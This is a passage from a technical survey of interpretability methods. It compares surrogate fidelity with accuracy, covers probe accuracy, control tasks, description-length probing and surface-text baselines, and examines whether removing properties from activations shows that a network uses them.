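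Similar accuracy, on the other hand, is weak evidence of fidelity. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. They can disagree on as few as 1% of cases, if the better one fixes some of the other's errors and adds none, or on as many as 19%, if they never make a mistake on the same case. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, a general result that also appears in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). Rules that are as accurate as a network may therefore be a poor guide to its individual decisions.

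### Fitting the network and missing the truth

The bound holds when fidelity is a count of matching answers, but it doesn't carry over directly to R². Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network and 0.67 against the true costs, while the network scored 0.87 against the true costs. The surrogate's accuracy was therefore 0.20 below the network's, even though its fidelity was only 0.08 short of perfect. A linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the true costs scored 0.78 against them.

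This is possible because R² uses squared errors, but the errors add up before they are squared. If errors are measured in standard deviations of the true costs, and the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the network's typical error is √0.13, or 0.36, and the surrogate's typical distance from the network is √0.08, or 0.28. In the worst case the two add up to 0.64, and the surrogate's R² is 1 − 0.64² = 0.59. In the best case they largely cancel, and R² is 0.99. If they are unrelated, their squares add up to 0.21, and R² is 0.79. A fidelity of 0.92 is compatible with all three results. The observed R² of 0.67 is below 0.79, which means that the surrogate's departures from the network tended to make the network's errors worse.

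Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to parts of its function that the linear surrogate couldn't capture. This explains only the drop from 0.87 to 0.78, the score of a linear model trained directly on the data. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same records, the direct model equals the surrogate plus a linear fit to the network's errors, *y(x)* − *f(x)*, and the two models would be identical if those errors had no linear trend. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 therefore comes from a linear trend in the network's errors, which carries over to the surrogate.

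The trend is surprisingly large. The network left only 0.13 of the variance in costs unexplained, so a simple linear correction would have removed most of its error. Eshbaugh does not report the spread over repeated runs for this dataset, and a rerun might well find a smaller gap. Even then, a faithful surrogate could be much less accurate than its network, as the arithmetic above shows.

Eshbaugh's other experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear surrogate on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested both on held-out homes from that range and on homes from the two extremes. The errors below are root-mean-square differences from the true prices, so lower is better.

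| Test homes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for the middle and highest incomes, but the surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network in the middle range and more accurate at the top. The network's error grew much faster than the surrogate's outside the training range. The fidelity score would be the same whether the surrogate differed from the network by being closer to the truth or further from it.

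The mismatch was different at the lowest incomes, where fidelity collapsed but the surrogate's accuracy was closer to the network's than in the middle range. Eshbaugh takes the low fidelity as a sign that the network's function is highly nonlinear in that region. Some of the drop may also come from the formula, because R² divides by the variance of the network's outputs, which could be smaller among homes with similar incomes.

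### Agents that affect their own inputs

Bewley applies Zhou's argument to agents, programs that act repeatedly in an environment, such as a controller that drives a simulated car. A situation usually has no single correct action, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is the agent's overall performance, such as how much reward it collects. Fidelity becomes ambiguous too, because each action affects the next situation. The average agreement between the surrogate and the original agent generally differs depending on whether researchers measure it over the states the original visits, the states the surrogate visits when it is in control, or states they find especially interesting.

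The accuracy bound does not apply here because the two agents soon stop receiving the same inputs. Suppose a surrogate chooses differently from the original on a random 0.1% of decisions. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one different choice is about 63%, and after that the surrogate may face situations the original would never have reached.

In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) imitated two controllers for simulated traffic, which avoided collisions by choosing among five levels of acceleration. The controllers were hand-coded programs, but the imitation method treated them as black boxes. The researchers grew a large decision tree from 125,000 recorded decisions, pruned it in stages, and tested the resulting trees as controllers. They report that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the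 largest ones, even though the largest agreed with the original controller on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases. They tentatively suggest that smaller trees change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

This result is based on very few failures. In 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, all but the most heavily pruned trees averaged one or two failures for one controller and three or four for the other. These counts included traffic jams as well as collisions. The 99.9% figure must refer to the controller that was written as a decision tree, because agreement with the other never exceeded about 97.5%. The experiment is weak evidence that smaller trees drive better, but it illustrates how little a tenth of a percentage point of agreement may matter to the crash rate.

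Bewley also discusses a tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to imitate a network playing a Mario game. The tree's reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and doubling the tree's size then brought no improvement. Bastani and colleagues improved a tree's performance by training it on the states it encountered itself, then analysed the tree to establish that the original network was stable and robust. Bewley considers this inference debatable, because the network may encounter quite different states from the tree.

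### Whether to report both scores

One could reply to Zhou and Bewley that reporting both scores does no harm as long as the purpose is clear. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) takes roughly this approach. It distinguishes the two purposes, says that it aims to explain, and mostly reports fidelity, while noting that the same analyses would work with accuracy. *Physics-Aware Distillation of a Grid Foundation Model for Real-Time Edge Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the scores separately, because the training method that best matched the true values for a power grid was generally not the one that best imitated the teacher model.

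Bewley sees "no coherent halfway point" between the two purposes and objects to training a surrogate for one score and then judging it by another. This is a good argument against choosing a surrogate by a combined score. If researchers who want to understand a network pick the tree with the best average of fidelity and accuracy, they may end up with one that corrects the network's mistakes instead of one that reproduces them.

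Zhou's argument is weaker as a case against reporting both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou calls accuracy useless for understanding a network, but fidelity alone could not have shown what share of the networks' errors the TREPAN trees repeat. A useful control from Stanton and colleagues is to train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and check how often it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the agreement probably comes from both students being accurate.

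Fidelity can also matter to someone who only wants to replace the network. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that a lender's new model may refuse people whom the old one would have approved, even if the new one is more accurate on average. A lender that replaces a network with a set of rules faces the same problem, and may reasonably accept slightly less accurate rules to reverse fewer decisions. This purpose is not one of Zhou's two, and it requires the kind of compromise that Bewley rejects, in which the lender decides how many reversed decisions to accept for each point of accuracy gained.

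## How probe accuracy is measured

Much of what researchers know about probe scores comes from part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts whether a word is a noun, a verb or one of a few dozen other categories. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used this task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to study ELMo, a language model whose activations were then a popular way to represent words, and their procedure is still the usual one.

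1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe cannot put the property into the activations.
2. Choose a layer, run every input through the network, and store the activations. For a property of a word, these are the activations at that word. For a property of a whole text, they are often the activations at the last token.
3. Attach the external labels. Hewitt and Liang took theirs from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text with 45 tags.
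4. Fit the probe on one part of the labelled data, here 39,832 sentences. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each tag and picks the tag with the largest. A small nonlinear probe puts one or two layers of hidden units in between.
5. Score the probe by its accuracy on sentences that it wasn't fitted to.

The choice in step 2 can change what the score means. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to test whether a language model saw particular benchmark questions during training. It takes the activations at the end of the question, before the correct answer appears. Activations from after the answer would also reflect how likely the model found that answer, so the probe might detect that the model is good at a question instead of that it has seen the question before.

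### Right where the network is wrong

None of these steps uses the network's output, so a probe can be right about inputs that the network gets wrong. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles, mathematics problems and factual questions in 16 variants. They compared the models' written answers with the predictions of a probe that used only the activations at the end of the question. The probe was more accurate in 10 of the 16.

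This comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it had trained on labelled examples of each task. Zhang and colleagues also relaxed step 1 slightly by training a small adjustment to the network's embedding layer along with the probe. To check that the probe wasn't solving the tasks by itself, they repeated the procedure on a network with random weights. On the easiest true-or-false puzzles, where guessing gives 50%, the probe scored 80.7% with the real network and 51.2% with the random one. They conclude that the accuracy comes from the network, but the evidence is weaker for the easiest multiple-choice version of one deduction task, where guessing gives 25% and the probe scored 57.2% on the random network. Some of its 100% on the real network may come from the probe's own training.

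The score also depends on the quality of the labels. If annotators mislabel a random 5% of the test inputs, a probe that always recovers the true value scores only 95%. For a two-valued property, a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, where the second term counts the inputs that both the probe and the annotators get wrong. If annotators instead always mislabel the same kind of word in the same way, the probe can learn their mistake and score higher by repeating it.

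### What 90% accuracy certifies

High accuracy on held-out inputs does establish that the activations carry information about the property, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum amount. Let *Z* be the property and *A* the activations. The entropy H(*Z*) measures the uncertainty about *Z* in bits, and it is exactly 1 bit for a property with two equally common values. H(*Z*|*A*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. The difference between them is the mutual information:

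I(*Z*; *A*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z*|*A*).

Suppose a probe is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs. It computes its prediction from the activations, so anyone who knows the activations is at least as well informed as someone who knows only the prediction. For a person who has only the prediction of a two-valued property, the one open question is whether the prediction is wrong. The uncertainty about that is at most

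h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

So H(*Z*|*A*) can't exceed h(*e*), and the activations contain at least 1 − h(*e*) bits about the property. At 90% accuracy, *e* is 0.1 and h(*e*) is 0.469, so the minimum is 0.53 bits. The minimum is 0.03 bits at 60% accuracy, 0.19 at 75%, 0.71 at 95% and 0.92 at 99%.

These figures hold only if the property is balanced. If 90% of inputs have the same value, a probe can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting that value. H(*Z*) is then only 0.469 bits, and the guaranteed information is zero. Measured accuracy is also an estimate. With 1,000 test inputs, a measured 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%, so the minimum for a balanced property could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.59 bits.

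A probe that outputs probabilities allows a tighter estimate. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) subtract the probe's cross-entropy from H(*Z*). Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. For English parts of speech, H(*Z*) was 3.61 bits and their probe's cross-entropy on BERT, another language model, was 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore contained at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

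### The input already contained the information

These bounds show less about the network than they seem to, because the network computes its activations from the input, and processing can't add information about the input. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a sentence's activations contain no more information about its syntax than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations also contain no less, because someone could in principle work out the sentence from them.

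Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs give different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this holds at the last token for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, for almost every choice of weights. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding could in principle give two prompts the same activations, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no such case in billions of comparisons across six language models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions.

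The theorem also holds for a network with random weights. Even before training, the network contains all the information about grammar, sentiment or truth that its input does, so the amount of information can't show what training has achieved. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Liang's paper, makes the same point with a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a separate network can classify its photographs.

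Smaller networks can lose information, as the invented loan network does without its age unit. In a network that loses nothing, layers can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the property. Similarly, a number's digits determine whether it is prime, but it is much easier to look up the answer in a list that marks each number as prime or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" is the better target for probing, but they don't offer a measure of it.

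### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already addressed a related problem, which is that a probe that scores well may have memorised the answer for each word. Most English words are usually the same part of speech each time they appear, so a probe that can recognise words from their activations can tag many words correctly by learning a list of words and their tags.

To measure this capacity, they designed a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. If "cat" drew "verb", it was tagged as a verb in every sentence. The network can't have learned these pairings because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can learn them for words in its training data but can only guess for new words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task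 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control. The probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech, because a probe with that much capacity could score well by learning the tags of individual words. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and removed much of the capacity to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most common way to limit probes at the time, had no such effect.

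Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech slightly better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this. According to the blog post, the result reopens the question without settling it.

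The reversal comes entirely from the control task. Between the two layers, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 points on the control task. So one layer can be more selective than another without representing parts of speech any better, if words are harder to identify from it.

Researchers still use control tasks widely, and Barez and colleagues include them in their standards for probing studies. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, probes for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question had a selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. The study uses the lower figure to support its claim that the second position carries nothing specific to the answer. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which probes language models for aspects of word meaning, uses selectivity as its main score and creates the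 control task by shuffling the real labels among words.

Subtracting the control probe's score only makes sense if the probe has a chance to memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks how decodable several properties become as language models train. For statistics of short word sequences, its training and test sets share no sequences, so memorised values are useless at test time. The control probe's R² was below zero throughout, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For two properties of sentence structure, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every stage of training. A negative value means that the probe predicted the random labels better than the real ones, which can happen when the real property depends on context and the random one depends only on the word.

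### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a direct measure of effort. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The measure is the fewest bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the activations make the property easy to predict, a short message is enough. The message also needs bits for the probe, since the receiver doesn't start with a trained one.

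Their online code handles this cost without ever sending the probe. The sender transmits a first small block of *t*₁ labels with no help from the activations, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block, which costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to each correct label. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels:

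description length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | activations), summed over the later labels, with *p* from the latest probe.

For example, 1,000 labels of a balanced two-valued property might be sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits, one per label. If a probe trained on those 100 examples at one layer needs only 0.2 bits per label, the other blocks take 80 and 100 bits, for a total of 280. If the probe at another layer needs 0.9 bits per label after 100 examples and reaches 0.2 only after 500, the total is 100 + 360 + 100 = 560 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second layer's probe needed far more examples to reach 0.2 bits per label.

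Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for those that don't need to be precise. It also removes unnecessary units. On ELMo's word embeddings, it reduced a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 units for parts of speech, but only to 214 and 137 for the control task.

The table gives their online description lengths, in thousands of bits, for a probe of the same starting size.

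| ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Part-of-speech description length | Control description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| first | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov trained the probe from a different random starting point, the two upper layers switched order in accuracy, but the order of the description lengths stayed the same.

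Description length and selectivity rank the layers differently. The first layer has the shorter description length for real tags, but the second has the higher selectivity, 7.9 points against 5.6. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control score. The difference in units doesn't explain it, since subtracting description lengths (control minus real) would also favour the second layer. Description length on its own is the better guide to where parts of speech are easiest to extract. Selectivity is more relevant when the concern is that the probe relies on word identity.

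Voita and Titov's comparison with an untrained network shows why effort is worth measuring. They kept ELMo's word embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones. On a larger tagging dataset, probes on the first layer were 97.8% accurate for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The description length was about 50% longer for the random network, at 294,000 bits compared with 192,000.

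Description length depends on the method used to compute it. On the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the trained network's second layer than for the random network (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 against 56,800). Belinkov notes that description length also depends on the choice of probe and dataset.

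### Simple or expressive probes

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that can't memorise much. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information. If the goal is to measure information, it doesn't matter whether the probe "found" the property or "learned the task".

They also object to the control task itself. A lookup table with no trained weights achieves the best possible accuracy on it by returning the stored tag for known words and the most common tag for the rest. Selecting probes for low control accuracy therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

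Hewitt and Liang offer one piece of evidence that expressive probes can mislead. Their hidden-layer probe mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals much more often than their linear probe did. They suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected a proper noun and a plural ending separately and combined them in a way that ELMo, the network being probed, does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe was still more accurate overall, so it is less likely than the linear probe to misrepresent what the activations contain.

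Their alternative to a control task is a control function, which deliberately removes information from the activations. They replaced each word's activations with a fixed vector for that word, discarding the context, and measured how much information was lost. With vectors from fastText, a standard collection, the loss for English parts of speech was 0.16 bits out of 3.61, so most of what the probe extracted from BERT was available from the word alone. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent as criteria for choosing probes.

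The choice between simple and complex probes depends largely on the purpose. An engineer checking whether a hidden layer reveals people's ages should use the strongest probe available, because anyone trying to extract that information would do the same. A researcher who wants to know how the network arranges information learns more from a linear probe. The units of the next layer also start by taking weighted sums, so they could pick up in a single step any property that a linear probe can decode, whether or not they do. Pimentel and colleagues concede this advantage of simple probes. Belinkov also describes the compromise of reporting accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex.

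### Classifiers that never see the network

A control task can show that a probe is memorising, but not that it relies on a shortcut that also works on new inputs. For example, if the dangerous requests in a dataset happen to be longer than the others, a probe for dangerous requests can score well by measuring length. Its selectivity will still be high, because length doesn't help predict random labels. Much recent work addresses this by training a second classifier on the raw text, with the same labels but no activations.

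*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a probe that detects unsafe prompts with a text classifier of the same type, using the same split of the data. The classifier's inputs are word counts, weighted to give common words less influence and rare words more (TF-IDF). The researchers also tried pairs of adjacent words, short sequences of characters, and prompt length alone, and used the best of the four as the baseline.

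Simple baselines, such as word counts, often score high. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort questions into six levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Word counts alone gave 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The probes did better than word counts, which the paper presents as evidence that the network represents more than wording. Comparing the probes only with guessing would still credit the network with about 56 percentage points of accuracy that word counts can achieve without it.

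*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or give in to their opinion. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random honest one. On two datasets of replies from the model Gemma, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.97 and 0.91, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. These gaps show that something is easier to extract from the activations than from word counts, but it could be word order or tone rather than sycophancy.

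Braun turned the comparison into a formal score called excess separability, which is the probe's accuracy minus that of a classifier built from surface features. These features are word embeddings averaged over the question, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives to the text. WikiMIA, a popular dataset for testing whether a model has seen a text before, has a serious flaw because its "seen" and "unseen" texts come from different periods. The classifier separated them with about 86% accuracy without using the model under test. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus with a held-out portion, it scored between 49% and 52%, close to guessing.

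Braun then found that the subtraction itself can create false discoveries. In simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, a test based on the largest excess at any layer raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. Adding features to make the control stricter can therefore weaken it. With so many features and so few examples, the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison.

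Braun's solution was to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights that add up to zero so that the surface classifier's score, which is the same at every layer, cancels out. Accuracy can also rise and fall across layers for superficial reasons, so Braun estimated the usual pattern from texts that the model had not seen and subtracted it. This worked in simulation, but on real models the estimate was noisier than the random variation that the test was meant to allow for. The p-value of the one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after Braun included the extra noise. A surface baseline is still worth reporting, but a small excess over it shouldn't count as a finding without an estimate of the uncertainty in both scores.

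### When a probe fails

Braun's tests included a language model whose training data repeated some of the benchmark questions 50 times, and the probes didn't detect those questions. The model may still have kept some trace of them. Fano's inequality gives a minimum but no maximum for the information in the activations, so a low score doesn't limit how much they could contain.

In the loan network, a probe could be trained to predict whether exactly one of the two inputs, high income and age over 40, is true. The two hidden units determine this completely, so their activations contain the full 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two units can separate the cases with one true input from those with none or two. A linear probe therefore gets at most three of the four input combinations right, which shows only that the activations contain at least 0.19 bits, while a probe with a small hidden layer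 can reach 100% accuracy.

More expressive probes can also fail to extract information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, which would mean the activations contain everything that the word's fastText vector does. But in Turkish, the best of 50 probes on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the best of 50 on fastText left 0.23. Under that assumption, about 38,000 training words weren't enough for the probes on BERT to extract all the part-of-speech information in the activations.

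A low score may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer, had too few examples or used noisy labels. This applies to networks trained on tables of data as much as to language models. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. A negative result is more informative if the researcher also reports how large an effect the procedure could detect. Braun did this by adding signals of known strength to simulated activations. The test detected the signals at least about 80% of the time once they raised the probe's accuracy by one or two points between the embedding layer and the best layer, so it could easily have missed weaker signals.

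## Whether an accurate probe shows that the network uses a property

Suppose a probe passes all of these checks. It predicts a property accurately on new inputs, it can't be doing so by memorising, and it beats every classifier trained on the raw text. It is natural to conclude that the network uses the property to produce its output, and Belinkov notes that early probing work largely took this for granted. The full argument runs as follows:

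- A probe can decode the property from the activations.
- Training encoded the property because it helps with the network's task.
- Later layers read whatever helps with the task.
- Therefore the network's output depends on the property.

The invented loan network is a counterexample, since a probe can decode age from it perfectly, but age has no effect on any decision. One could reply that nobody trained that network, and that real training wouldn't produce a unit that encodes a useless property.

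### Properties that the task did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks learn to encode only the properties that help with their task. Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two more datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they also trained each network on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which the property varied. They then used a probe to predict the property in new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

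The table shows the results for one of their four designs, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. The last two columns come from networks that learned their word embeddings from scratch.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, embeddings from scratch | Constant, embeddings from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
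| number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Whether the property varied in training made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Across all four designs and three properties, the probes on the ordinary networks with ready-made embeddings were more accurate by 0.8 points on average and by 2.7 at most.

Much of the decodable information came from the ready-made embeddings, which another system had learned from large amounts of text, so the probe was partly measuring what had helped with a different task. For networks that learned embeddings from scratch, probe accuracy was much lower but still above 50%, and it was again about the same whether or not the property had varied.

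Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences in their datasets automatically, and their procedure agreed with existing labels on only 88% to 89% of sentences, so some present-tense verbs probably ended up in the past-tense data. Their last experiment avoids this problem. A network received two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so the *c* was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect it considerably more often than chance. When they shrank the network's representation from 600 units to 10, the probe got worse but the network did the task equally well.

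This is less surprising given that even an untrained network can preserve everything in its input. A property can remain after training simply because training didn't remove it, and training may not remove it if the network has plenty of spare units.

### Information that does not reach the answer

For a general-purpose model, almost any property helps with some task. Representing people helps a model answer questions about photographs, but the model may not need that information to answer a question about a bicycle. So even if a model learned to encode a property because it was useful, it may not use that property to answer a particular question.

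Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied three models of this kind. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a certain object. They then trained probes on the hidden layers and on the logits, which are the scores the model gives to each possible next token. With the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best hidden layer correctly classified whether a photograph contained a person 94% of the time, even though the questions were about other things. A probe given only the two highest logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

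The model therefore represents people in detail, but its yes-or-no scores show no sign of them. This is only indirect evidence that people don't influence the answer. If a person in the picture pushed the model towards "yes" for chairs and towards "no" for bears, the effects could cancel out over many questions and a linear probe would miss them. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role.

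The result also depends on what counts as the output. A probe that received several hundred of the highest logits detected people 92% of the time. The logits therefore still contain information about people, but mostly in the logits of tokens that the model would hardly ever produce as an answer. Similarly, in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that activations in text-only models keep information about correct continuations other than the one the model goes on to write.

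### Removing a property from the activations

The direct way to test whether an output depends on a property is to change the property and see whether the output changes. This is easy if the property is an input. You can change an applicant's age, run the loan network again, and see that the decision stays the same, without using a probe. But it is hard to change a word's part of speech without changing the word, so researchers who study such properties change the network's activations instead.

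Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and measure how much worse the network does its task. Suppose a linear probe for a two-valued property has weights *w*, and the network's activations for some input are *h*. The method replaces *h* with

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This deletes the part of the activations that the probe was reading, so the probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction. The researchers therefore train one, delete its direction too, and repeat until the latest probe is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common value.

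The deletion experiment had two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion could do damage. The other gives the network the true value of the property after the deletion and retrains its final step. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time. Each of its layers has 768 units, so at most 768 directions can be removed.

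| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
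| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detect phrase boundaries well above the baseline, yet deleting the information about these boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. Deleting information about grammatical relations lowered word accuracy by 87 points, but it removed nearly the whole layer, and random deletion was almost as harmful. Only about 5 of the 87 points are specific to grammatical relations, so it is less clear that BERT uses them, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that they are important for word prediction.

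Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance. With only six properties, the test could easily have missed a fairly strong correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that decodability doesn't guarantee use, because one clear case is enough to show this.

Even that case covers only the last layer. Deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did reduce its accuracy at guessing hidden words, so the network may use the boundaries earlier and only carry them along afterwards. Deletion can also be incomplete. When the researchers deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. The method deletes only what a linear probe can read, and the later layers apparently rebuilt the tags from what was left. Barez and colleagues add that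 a network may have a second copy of the information or another way of computing its answer. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the network wasn't using the property.

### When age and income go together

Removal can also delete too much. Suppose that 45% of applicants in the loan network example now have a high income and are over 40, 45% have neither property, 5% have only a high income, and 5% are only over 40. Income and age then coincide for 90% of applicants. The network's decisions still depend on income alone, and 90% of them still match repayment.

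| Hidden layer | Best age probe | Accuracy of the loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 100% | 90% |
| age unit deleted | 90% | 90% |
| age and income units deleted | 50% | 50% |

Deleting the age unit changes no decisions, which is the correct result for a network that doesn't use age. But a probe can still predict age with 90% accuracy from the income unit. A researcher who keeps deleting units until no probe can predict age better than chance must also delete the income unit. Every applicant then gets the same decision, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network was using age.

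The controls don't reliably prevent this mistake. In a network with two units, deleting two random directions also removes all the information, so the random control would reveal the problem. In a hidden layer with hundreds of units, random deletion would leave income almost intact, and the control would seem to confirm that age mattered.

The control that supplies the true age does a little better. The retrained network could use age as a stand-in for income and be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The remaining gap of 8 points is a sign that the deletion removed something besides age. But the control is weakest when the properties are hardest to separate. If age and income coincided for 99% of applicants, accuracy would recover to 89.2%, and few researchers would worry about a gap of 0.8 points.

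Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even the first deletion can go wrong. Their theorem covers linear probes that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Even when some of the activations reveal the property perfectly, such a probe will put weight on a correlated property if that property also separates the cases closest to the boundary, because the extra weight widens the margin.

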